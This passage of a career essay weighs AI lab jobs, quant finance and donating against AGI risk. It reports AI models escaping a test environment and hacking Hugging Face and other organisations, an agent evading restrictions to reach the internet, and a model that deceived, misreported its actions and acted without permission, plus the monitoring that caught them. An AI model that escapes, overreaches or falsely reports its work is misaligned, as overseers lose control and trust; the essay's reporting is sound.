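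The letter's effect on decisions is hard to separate from that of other events that month. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day the letter appeared, Altman suggested in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace development, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). He could hardly have been reacting to the letter's publication, but he may well have known that his senior staff were signing it.

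Officials had more direct power. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined it. The signatories wanted a way to apply such restraint deliberately and across countries. Some months after the break-in, the White House brought together the heads of the big technology companies, who promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. That is much less than the signatories had requested.

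John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more modest reason for signing. He thought the statement would create common knowledge, meaning that people would know that others were worried and that those others knew it too. An engineer who fears that her lab is moving too fast may keep quiet because she thinks she is alone. After July she could see hundreds of colleagues' names, and a manager who wanted to slow something down could point to them. Schulman also hoped that labs would start designing ways to slow down before the government stepped in. Anthropic introduced one in November, but Amodei had signed the statement himself, so its introduction doesn't show that his staff persuaded him.

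### The pauses of 2026

The Hugging Face break-in led to OpenAI's first pause, in which it stopped part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Reuters had found that, until the incident, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, and that employees struggled to keep up with the data. Staff therefore had good reason to want to slow down before July, but the company did so only after its models had attacked another business.

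Staff probably had more influence over what OpenAI did next. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that OpenAI expanded its existing automated monitoring, aiming to produce an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If a team can't show within that time that a serious warning is a false alarm, it is supposed to stop the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it watches. Before July, a researcher who proposed using that much computing would presumably have had to fight for it. After a crisis, managers need something to install, and people with a tested system are well placed to supply it.

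The monitoring proved useful in September, when an agent in training got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, and OpenAI then paused most work with its most capable models until it had better precautions. Whoever built the monitor had a large effect on the company's behaviour that week without having to persuade its executives.

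The best example of staff influence so far became public on 28 September. OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns about the model during internal testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and carried on with tasks without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said publicly that it hadn't met the company's standard.

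This case nearly passes the whole test. OpenAI didn't release a planned product, and it named the concerns and the official responsible. The September incident had involved a different model, and no regulator is known to have demanded the decision. Simpler causes can't be fully ruled out, because OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and Altman had just publicly endorsed a slowdown. In a calmer month, the same test results might have led only to a warning in the documentation. But the researchers had the results, the company had a standard to compare them with, and Jain was in a position to say that the model had failed, so none of them needed to rebel.

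The following month was less encouraging. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissals, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns, but some of the dismissed employees' former colleagues may have become more cautious about what they say.

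*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that by late November, many employees at both companies no longer believed their newest models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Six days after the article appeared, Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay.

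Anthropic's spokesperson already mentions the delay in the article, so the article can't have caused it. The arguments inside the company may have. Amodei says the company wanted better security and alignment before training the next generation of models, and denies that any incident prompted the decision. But Anthropic had admitted in July that Claude had hacked three organisations, and OpenAI had already paused twice. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* adds that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. Anthropic changed its decision and many employees were worried, but there is no public account of who persuaded whom.

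The six-week delay does seem to be a real sacrifice. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, largely from teams that make its models more capable, and was now moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (Hornstein) reports that earlier promises to slow down had unsettled some customers. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) notes that this will make up some of the lost time. The 1,008 hours are therefore the most the delay could have achieved, even before allowing for the other labs.

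Staff who win an argument about release may also achieve less than they hoped. One proposal at both companies is to keep the most powerful models for internal use. That protects the public from criminals who would misuse them, but the lab could still use them to build even more powerful successors. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". For an employee who mainly fears runaway AI research, whether the lab trains a model and what it uses the model for matter more than the launch date.

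### Successes that nobody hears about

These cases are a biased sample because all of them are public. Suppose staff at a lab raise 100 serious objections in a year and win 30 of them. Outsiders might hear about only one of the wins, because companies seldom announce mistakes they nearly made, and about seven of the 70 defeats, because people resign over them or talk to journalists. Staff would then have won one in eight of the publicly known disputes, or 12.5 per cent, when their true success rate was 30 per cent.

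The public record can also overstate insiders' influence, because companies tend to publicise decisions that make them look careful, and some unhappy former staff keep quiet, as many of OpenAI's did while its exit agreements forbade criticism. On balance, the record probably still understates that influence, especially on small technical matters such as adding a test or correcting a faulty one. It is likely to be more accurate about big decisions, because customers notice when a promised model doesn't appear, and a large group of overruled researchers rarely stays silent for years.

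The bias is a reason to raise one's estimate of insiders' influence somewhat, but it can't support any particular claim of secret influence. People who have spent years at a lab have a strong motive to believe they made it safer, and they can easily exaggerate a story that nobody outside can check. An applicant can ask the people she would work with for an example of a decision they changed, what the company had planned before, and what it gave up to change course. They may not be free to answer fully, but several vague answers would be some evidence that they have little influence.

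### Cheap measures and expensive ones

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes an unusually modest case for working inside a lab. His essay *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that is racing ahead and mostly ignores the risk of losing control of its AI, though about ten employees take that risk seriously. They can't stop the company or make it spend heavily on safety, but he thinks they could still reduce the danger by introducing measures that need few resources and cause their colleagues little trouble. One such measure might be a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions for signs of sabotage. The argument would hold even if every large decision at the company went against them.

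Holden Karnofsky proposes a more ambitious version. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview that year with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared AI safety with campaigns for farm animals. Campaigners had spent years trying to turn people vegan or ban factory farming. They achieved much more when they asked companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, because the change cost each company little and a few protesters could embarrass it into agreeing. Once several had promised, others followed. Karnofsky estimated that companies had kept about half of these promises, perhaps more.

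He thinks a safety-minded lab can do the same for AI. It can develop precautions that need few resources, show that a company can adopt them and stay competitive, and let others copy them or regulators require them. This makes an employee's technical skill part of her influence. If she can cut a safeguard's share of computing power from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, she may not need to persuade anyone that the danger is great. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, thinks influence inside a company comes from doing work that colleagues respect, understanding what decision-makers need, and choosing carefully which arguments to have.

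Critics of lab jobs expect commercial pressure to defeat expensive proposals, and they expect staff to become less inclined to object. People who think a lab is reckless tend to turn down its offers or leave, as Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and those who stay are on average more comfortable with its plans. Fast hiring can have a similar effect. At Anthropic, at least 82 per cent of the staff in September 2026 had arrived since the end of 2024, when the company was already well funded and well known. Some of the newcomers surely care about safety as much as the early staff, but the company no longer hires only people willing to join a small, risky venture for its mission.

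The events of 2026 fit both accounts fairly well. Monitoring, tests and written standards improved, but most of the expensive changes came after a public failure. Anthropic's delay is the main evidence against the critics, because it was costly and followed no immediate crisis. Mills' report supports the critics, since many employees evidently thought the executives were still doing too little.

Karnofsky and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* disagree about why it is so hard to get labs to adopt expensive measures. Many people think every lab would like to slow down but fears that the others won't, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the problem that way in July. Karnofsky had rejected this view a year earlier. He thought too many competitors didn't believe in the danger or didn't care, and would celebrate if Anthropic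 dropped out. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, and he accepts that nobody can regard him as independent.

His description of the competitors looks less accurate now that senior people at OpenAI, Google and Meta have asked for a way to slow down. They may not mean it, since signing a request is much easier than delaying a model. But whether or not they do, there is a limit to what staff can achieve by persuading their own employer. Amodei's November proposals show roughly where that limit is. He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. So a chief executive who believes in the policy is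 willing to adopt about a sixth to a quarter of the proposed wait while his competitors remain free to ignore it.

Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. An employee who wants a longer wait has some chance of being heard, but one who wants the company to stop now would have to change Amodei's mind, and would probably do better to work for a law or treaty that bound every lab.

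### Founders, team leads and new engineers

A founder or chief executive can decide whether the company trains a model and what it asks of governments. They have to consider investors, competitors and the staff they need to keep, but they can delay a training run without persuading anybody above them. The people cited as proof that safety-minded insiders have influence at Anthropic are often its founders. Their influence is little evidence of what a new hire could do at a company that already has 5,300 employees.

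The head of a safety team can decide how to test a model and whether the results are good enough. Her power over the release depends on whether the company has given her a formal part in that decision. Jain had a standard to apply before a scheduled release, whereas Leike had been promised computing power and depended on other people to provide it. Somebody considering a senior job should find out whether she could delay a release herself or only advise someone who can.

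A new engineer can influence a lab mostly through her work, though she can also ask questions and sign letters. Her clearest route is to find something important and convince somebody senior that it matters. Suppose she has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a serious fault that her colleagues would miss. If she finds one, there is a 50 per cent chance that her team lead takes it up, and then a 20 per cent chance that the executives delay the model by six weeks. That gives a 1 per cent chance of a delay each year, or an expected delay of about ten hours.

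These are guesses, and the last probability matters most. At a lab where executives would delay only 2 per cent of the time, she can expect to add one hour a year, about as much as an average capabilities recruit takes away. If she hasn't found a fault but thinks the lab is going too fast, she has to compete with hundreds of colleagues who have already told the executives the same thing. Finding a fault also helps her if the executives first say no. The lab may come back to it after the next incident, and a small repair may be approved because it doesn't force any executive to choose between safety and the schedule.

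## What a quantitative finance job does apart from paying well

The case for taking a quantitative finance job rests mainly on the pay, because the job gives a recruit no AI model to test or release to delay. But the work also affects how well markets function, keeps her from doing something else, and teaches her skills she might later use in AI. A few people have also used trading firms or funds to get directly involved in AI.

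### Easier trading and the race for speed

A market maker is a firm that always offers both to buy and to sell, for example buying a share at $99.99 and selling it at $100.01. Anyone who needs to sell can do so immediately, without waiting for a buyer. Investors pay for this through the spread, the gap between the two prices. If competition between quant firms halves the spread to one cent, a pension fund buying 10 million shares saves half a cent a share, or $50,000.

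The main defence of quantitative finance is that it makes markets work better, and there is good evidence for this. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge 2026) reviews research from the years when fast trading firms were taking over market making. Algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Fast traders also tended to push prices towards their lasting level and correct temporary errors. But they made markets more fragile in one respect, because they worsened the "flash crash" of May 2010, though they didn't start it.

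The problem is competition on speed. Suppose news raises the value of the share to $100.10. The market maker's offer to sell at $100.01 is now nine cents too cheap, so it rushes to cancel the offer while other fast firms rush to accept it. If it is too slow, it needs nine ordinary trades at a cent each to recover the loss, so it charges everybody a wider spread to cover the risk. Each firm has to keep spending on speed because a slower one loses money, even though none gains an advantage when they all spend.

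*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) counts these races. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so researchers can't see who lost. Britain's financial regulator, where O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. There were about 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The paper counts a race when at least two firms try for the same price almost simultaneously, usually within about 200 millionths of a second, and some succeed while others fail.

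Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, for an average prize of about £2. But races made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. They cost investors roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. Extrapolated to the world's stock markets, the prizes came to about $5 billion a year, with estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would make trading 17 per cent cheaper, though the estimate ranges from 7 to 42 per cent depending on how they define a race.

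The global figure is a bold extrapolation from nine weeks on one exchange, and it leaves out bonds, currencies, futures and options. It is also old, but *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of trading data from the American exchange CME, still relies on the London results because public data feeds omit the failed orders.

Much of the $5 billion that the firms win passes from investors to fast traders, so it isn't the same as what society loses. The waste is what firms spend to win that money, on microwave links, special hardware, buildings next to exchanges and clever staff. In theory, competition pushes that spending up towards the full amount to be won.

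Aquilina and colleagues agree with the industry's defenders that electronic trading has made markets cheaper to use, but they note that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Somebody who joins a quant firm in 2027 can't take credit for that fall, and costs have less room left to fall further.

They favour replacing continuous trading with very frequent auctions, in which arriving a millionth of a second earlier brings no advantage. Aldridge objects that no new price can form between auctions. She cites Taiwan's stock exchange, which switched from auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but fast traders took more of the gains and individual investors in small companies lost more. Taiwan's auctions had been about five seconds apart, at least 500,000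 times the usual winning margin in a race, so the switch is weak evidence about much more frequent auctions.

The races can explain only a small part of quant firms' income. Jane Street alone had trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025, including gains on long-term investments, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). Firms also earn money by taking the other side of ordinary trades and by predicting prices over minutes, days or months.

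Better predictions have some value to society, because accurate prices help investors decide which companies to fund. But the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that a trader can make a fortune by learning something slightly before everybody else, even if nobody would use the knowledge in the meantime. Suppose a firm's model predicts at ten o'clock a price rise that the whole market would have seen by noon. The firm may make millions from the people who sold to it, but the earlier prediction doesn't lead any company to invest sooner.

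A recruit who wants her work to do some good should ask how her desk makes its money. Quoting prices for bonds that few other firms will trade helps people who need to sell them, while cancelling an order a microsecond faster mostly takes money from another fast firm.

Quant firms also affect AI directly by buying computing power. Jane Street's contracts with the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Crusoe are reportedly worth $19 billion in total (McMurray). In the short run, Jane Street competes with the labs for chips, but its spending also helps pay for more data centres. The contracts equal only about 2 per cent of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed, mostly for computing, so one trader adds very little to the AI boom this way.

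### Whether finance takes people from better work

The larger loss may be the work these people would otherwise have done. In their classic paper *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argue that able people go where they can use their ability on the largest scale and keep most of the reward. When they start companies, the economy grows. They can get just as rich by competing for wealth that already exists, which economists call rent-seeking, but then growth slows. Across countries, the paper found faster growth where more students studied engineering and slower growth where more studied law.

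The study used law students as a stand-in for rent-seekers and had no comparable measure for traders. Fast growth may also attract students into engineering, in which case the growth came first. The theory could still be right about whole economies, but it can't predict whether a particular mathematician would otherwise have started a company or written advertising software.

In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (2017), Benjamin Lockwood, Charles Nathanson and Glen Weyl gathered existing estimates of how much each profession adds to or takes from other people's incomes. An early version of the paper estimated that finance takes about 60 cents from other people for each dollar of pay, while research adds about five dollars. If the finance estimate is taken literally, a trader who earns $600,000 a year costs everyone else $360,000. If she donates $200,000, each donated dollar has to do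 $1.80 of good to offset that loss.

Lockwood and his co-authors warn that these estimates are very uncertain. They are also averages for a profession that includes many people outside quant firms. If she is replaceable at the firm, society loses only the difference between what she and the runner-up would each have done outside finance, which could be a lot if she had a good plan for a company and he had none.

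*Superstar (and Entrepreneurial) Engineers in Finance Jobs* (Nandini Gupta and Isaac Hacamo, 2018) found that growth in the financial sector attracted unusually talented engineers and reduced the number who later started companies. This is closer to a recruit's choice because it concerns people who could have either worked in finance or started a company.

Pian Shu's research on MIT graduates from 1994 to 2012 is more reassuring. Among science and engineering graduates, those with better grades tended to produce more patents later and were less likely to take a first job in finance. So finance may not have taken the most promising inventors. The two studies' findings are compatible, since a good founder needn't have excellent grades or any patents. Neither study followed people who were choosing between finance and work on AI risk, so a recruit still has to judge her own alternative.

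### Skills, secrecy and what AI is changing

Some of what a quant learns is useful in AI. Engineers learn to keep thousands of chips busy. XTX Markets, for example, claims to have more than 25,000 graphics processors, which AI labs also use to train models. Researchers get used to checking results on fresh data, a useful habit for anyone testing whether a model is safe. Traders practise estimating probabilities and lose money when they get them wrong.

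The skills people learn in quantitative finance prepare them better for some AI jobs than for others. Quants don't learn at work how a model might deceive its testers or how a law gets through parliament, and their colleagues are unlikely to know the people who work on such things. Those colleagues may know rich donors and future founders, which helps someone who wants to start an organisation. An engineer's easiest move into AI may be to a lab's capabilities team, the job that a person worried about AGI might most want to avoid.

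Secrecy makes it harder for a trader to prove what she has learned. Charles Martinez, who runs academic outreach at G-Research, says in a Bloomberg article carried by The Business Times that when a friend at OpenAI talks about his work, a quant has to answer, "Yeah, I did something, but I can't tell you." A safety researcher who has published papers can show them to a government or a grant-maker, while a trader can show mainly that a selective firm hired and kept her.

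Trading firms also commonly use non-compete terms, which bar people who leave from working for a competitor, sometimes for a year or more. Many firms pay them during this time. Someone moving to a nonprofit or government job that the terms don't cover may therefore get a paid year to retrain. Whether the terms cover an AI lab depends on the contract, and this is less clear now that several quant firms have their own AI labs. If they do, someone who expects AGI three years after she leaves would lose a third of that time to a twelve-month ban.

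Her skills may also lose their value quickly. *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job* (Davies, 2026) reports that Giuseppe Paleologo, head of quant research at the hedge fund Balyasny, had tried several times to model crowding. Crowding happens when many funds analyse the same data with similar methods and end up holding the same shares. If they all try to sell at once, there aren't enough buyers and they lose far more than they expected. With help from two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra, Paleologo produced a 35-page report that he described as the conclusion of years of thinking.

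The models could find elegant mathematics, but Paleologo had to tell Astra that crowding was a problem and what a solution would look like. Dan Taylor, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Man Systematic, says language models are already slightly changing the skills he looks for. Davies thinks quant funds might even start hiring humanities graduates, because understanding markets and asking good questions will matter more once anyone can solve the equations.

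Paleologo's account is one experienced man's story about a problem he had studied for years, so it is less reassuring for a recruit whose main strength is solving hard equations. Like a junior safety researcher at a lab, she will need to learn quickly which questions are worth asking. But she will be learning to judge questions about markets, and much of that won't help her with AI.

### Three founders who moved trading money into AI

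High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, is the clearest case of quant trading leading to a direct role in AI. Liang Wenfeng co-founded it in the mid-2010s, and it came to rely on machine learning for its trading. In 2021 it began building a cluster of about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips for roughly 1 billion yuan, then about $155 million. The timing was lucky, because the American government restricted sales of such chips to China the following year. In 2023 Liang used High-Flyer's money and computing power to start an AI company, DeepSeek. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day.

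High-Flyer's engineers had built a computing cluster that was useful for AI, so their skills carried over. But Liang, not the engineers, could decide to spend the firm's resources on a new AI company. An employee who saved $250,000 a year would have needed about 600 years to buy the cluster.

Sam Bankman-Fried joined Jane Street in 2014, intending to give away much of his pay, and left in 2017 to start Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. He later founded the exchange FTX. In April 2022 Anthropic, then just over a year old, raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from Alameda. FTX and Alameda collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud for misusing FTX customers' money.

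His shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so they gave him no formal say in the company. The investment helped pay for Anthropic's early growth, but other investors might have supplied some of that money if he hadn't. The bankruptcy administrators sold the stake, by then about 8 per cent of the company, for roughly $1.3 billion in 2024. Even if later funding rounds had reduced it to 2 per cent, it would have been worth $28 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking in November 2026.

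Leopold Aschenbrenner came to finance through AI. He worked for FTX's charitable fund and then on OpenAI's superalignment team, until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputes OpenAI's account. Later that year he published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay predicting rapid progress in AI, and started a hedge fund of the same name. He had no trading experience, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The fund bet on companies that supply chips, memory and data centres, and bought a stake in Anthropic.

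The fund gained 439 per cent in the first half of 2026 and then lost 67 per cent in July, according to Financial Express' *439% returns made him an AI investing star*. A dollar invested at the start of January was worth $5.39 at the end of June and about $1.78 at the end of July, while a dollar invested at the start of July was worth 33 cents by the end of that month.

Aschenbrenner could have been right about AI and still lost most of his investors' money, because the fund had borrowed to buy shares. Financial Express puts its leverage at roughly four times, which means $100 of shares for every $25 of its own money. If those shares fall by 15 per cent, they are worth $85, and after the $75 debt only $10 of its own money is left. To get back to four times leverage, the fund has to sell $45 of shares and keep $40. If prices then rise by 18 per cent, its own money recovers to only $17, instead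 of the $25 it would have had without the forced sale.

When its banks demanded more cash, the fund sold most of its listed shares to Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel at a discount, according to Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses*.

Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, also lost money in the turmoil. *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who attributed the $15 billion loss to the firm's exposure to the fund. A source quoted by Doherty and colleagues said that the investment and losing bets on Asian shares had together caused part of the loss.

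The broader explanation is more plausible. Situational Awareness had managed a little over $20 billion before the crisis, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, and 67 per cent of that is about $13 billion across all its investors. Jane Street also said its stake was flat for the year, so at least part of what it lost in July was profit it had made since January. Jane Street could afford the loss because it had earned more than $40 billion in trading revenue so far that year.

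Situational Awareness survived, and by November it managed more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. Aschenbrenner had already bought back into AI shares and was discussing a return to borrowing. Shares in SharonAI, a data-centre company in which the fund held more than $440 million of shares at the end of September, fell by 58 per cent in October, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24*. At the valuation Anthropic was seeking, the fund's stake amounts to less than half a per cent of the company. Aschenbrenner may well have influenced more people with the essay he wrote before he had a fund than with the fund itself.

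All three men controlled large amounts of capital, most of it other people's. Their employees didn't gain the same influence, and neither do the staff of a firm that makes similar investments. Jane Street invested early in Anthropic, but that doesn't give a junior trader any say over what Anthropic builds or whether Jane Street keeps its shares.

These cases are also well known because they were spectacular. Many people have started trading firms that stayed small or closed, and many more have spent their careers as employees, but nobody writes about their lack of influence on AI. Even among these three cases, one ended in fraud and another nearly failed within about two years. In all three, the money went mainly into building more AI, which someone who took a trading job because she feared AGI might not regard as a success.

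Founding a firm also takes time that a recruit may not have. Liang started DeepSeek about eight years after he started High-Flyer, and Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic eight years after he joined Jane Street. Someone who joins a quant firm in January 2027 and does equally well would reach that point in 2035.

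## What donated money can still change

Most quants have no fund of their own and can give only from their pay. Suppose one gives $200,000 a year to AI safety and, as with Ana, nearly all of it is her marginal contribution. How much good it does depends on what useful projects still lack and how much other people give. Others may soon give far more, mostly because of one company's shares.

### What donations have paid for and what they cost

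Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Since then they have paid for much of the field's best-known work, including METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, the forecast *AI 2027*, and the campaign that stopped a moratorium on American states' AI laws. Donors also fund training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Many of the people governments hired for their AI safety institutes had learned the subject on grant-funded fellowships.

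Grants also pay for outsiders who can investigate a lab. Redwood Research was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety. A lab could pay consultants to do the same investigation, but they would find it harder to publish something the lab disliked because they depend on its fees.

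A charity that gets most of its money from Coefficient chose these successes, and there is no matching list of grants that achieved nothing. But some of the grants clearly made a difference. For example, Coefficient gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major lab to start an organisation. Both had other offers, which the grantmaker thinks they would probably have taken if Coefficient had been slower.

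The terms of Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers, as listed on the site Granted AI, are a rough guide to what a researcher costs. A fellow receives $3,850 a week, or $200,200 over a full year, which is almost exactly the quant's donation. Computing costs about $15,000 a month, or another $180,000 a year. The fellowship lasts only four months, so each place costs about $127,000, excluding mentors' pay. More than 40 per cent of the first group went on to do safety work at Anthropic, so a donor who funds similar training elsewhere may partly be paying for the labs' recruitment.

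Many projects are much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* announced a $1 million funding round from the platform grantmaking.ai, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The quant would need 180 years to match Redwood's grant, but she could pay for four to 40 projects of this size every year.

### Why 2025 looked like a good year to give

In January 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that AI safety had unusually good opportunities for individual donors. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided more than half of the field's philanthropic money, which it gives through Coefficient. It had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside America, and research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Some capable organisations had therefore lost their most likely funder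 for reasons largely unrelated to their quality.

Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. If so, $200,000 from a quant to one of them would do as much good as another $400,000 to $1 million from Good Ventures.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also had more good applications by 2025 than it could support. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy ones when he helped choose the fund's grants in 2021.

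Some kinds of work weren't short of money, though. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. A strong researcher with a conventional proposal could probably get a grant without the quant's help. The quant's money was most valuable to people whom Good Ventures wouldn't fund.

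### Whether organisations lack money or people

Coefficient gave more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give over $1 billion in 2026. If it still supplies at least half of the total, philanthropists will spend between $1 billion and $2 billion on the field that year. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

The large funders mostly say they lack people to choose grants. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. He says that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually sits in an account for another year. If the quant could do this job, and spending $30 million one year sooner made it 0.7 per cent more useful, her work would be worth $210,000, slightly more than her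 $200,000 donation. Muehlhauser is trying to recruit people, so his figures may be generous. Funders also turn down most applicants, because they want experience in the field and good judgement about people.

To a charity, a shortage of grantmakers looks just like a shortage of money, because the charity can't hire anyone while its application waits in a queue. A donor who knows the field well enough to judge a project herself can avoid this delay by funding it directly. But if she gives to a large fund that already has more money than its staff can handle, she may only add to the backlog.

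### Anthropic's listing and the promised donations

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The company is putting 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. Other staff have also pledged shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts with non-voting Class N shares. It adds three shares for each share given by longer-serving staff and one for each share given by newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays estimates by TechCrunch.

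| Source of money | Estimated value | Share price used |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | about $95 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | $83 |
| Other staff pledges | $23 billion | market price |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion | market price |

These promises total about $268 billion, more than 50 times everything donors had given to AI safety by mid-2026. The fund may receive another 2 per cent of the company if the share price passes $124.50. The matching gifts are about 2.3 times the staff pledges, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the better rate.

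All these values move with the share price. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell as low as $73.85 and were back at about $106 on 30 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026) dates the low to 25 November. The founders together held about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so their pledge was worth about $100 billion at the low and $144 billion five days later. The difference of about $44 billion is more than eight times everything donors have ever given to AI safety.

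Most of this money is in shares that can't be sold yet. Staff other than the founders could sell a tenth at once. The lock-up releases several smaller batches between 15 December and early February, and a larger one after the annual results. The timetable in *Anthropic Aktie* puts the largest batch, about 3 billion shares, after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May at the latest. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that only about 22 per cent of the locked shares could be free by early May, and that the founders can't sell most of theirs for a year. The Associated Press notes that many employees also can't give away most of their shares before the spring.

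Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to the amount donors intend to give. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects roughly $40 billion, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. He assumes that OpenAI lists its shares too. Both figures cover giving to every cause, from malaria to animal welfare.

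### The same $200,000 after a tenfold rise

Suppose donors now spend $1.5 billion a year on AI safety, and that each extra dollar is worth less in proportion to the total. When the total doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good. A gift of *d* dollars after the rise is then worth as much as

*d* × (*F*₀ / *F*₁)

dollars were before it, where *F*₀ is the old total and *F*₁ the new one. If the total rises tenfold to $15 billion, the quant's $200,000 does as much good as $20,000 does today. To keep her present effect she would have to give $2 million a year, more than three times her whole pay of $600,000.

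Each extra dollar does less good because donors tend to fund the best projects first. Berger expects this to happen in global health, where the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more, according to Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*. Berger regards this as good news because it would mean that donors had already funded the cheapest ways of saving lives. The quant should also be pleased if AI safety gets ten times as much money, even though her own gift would matter less.

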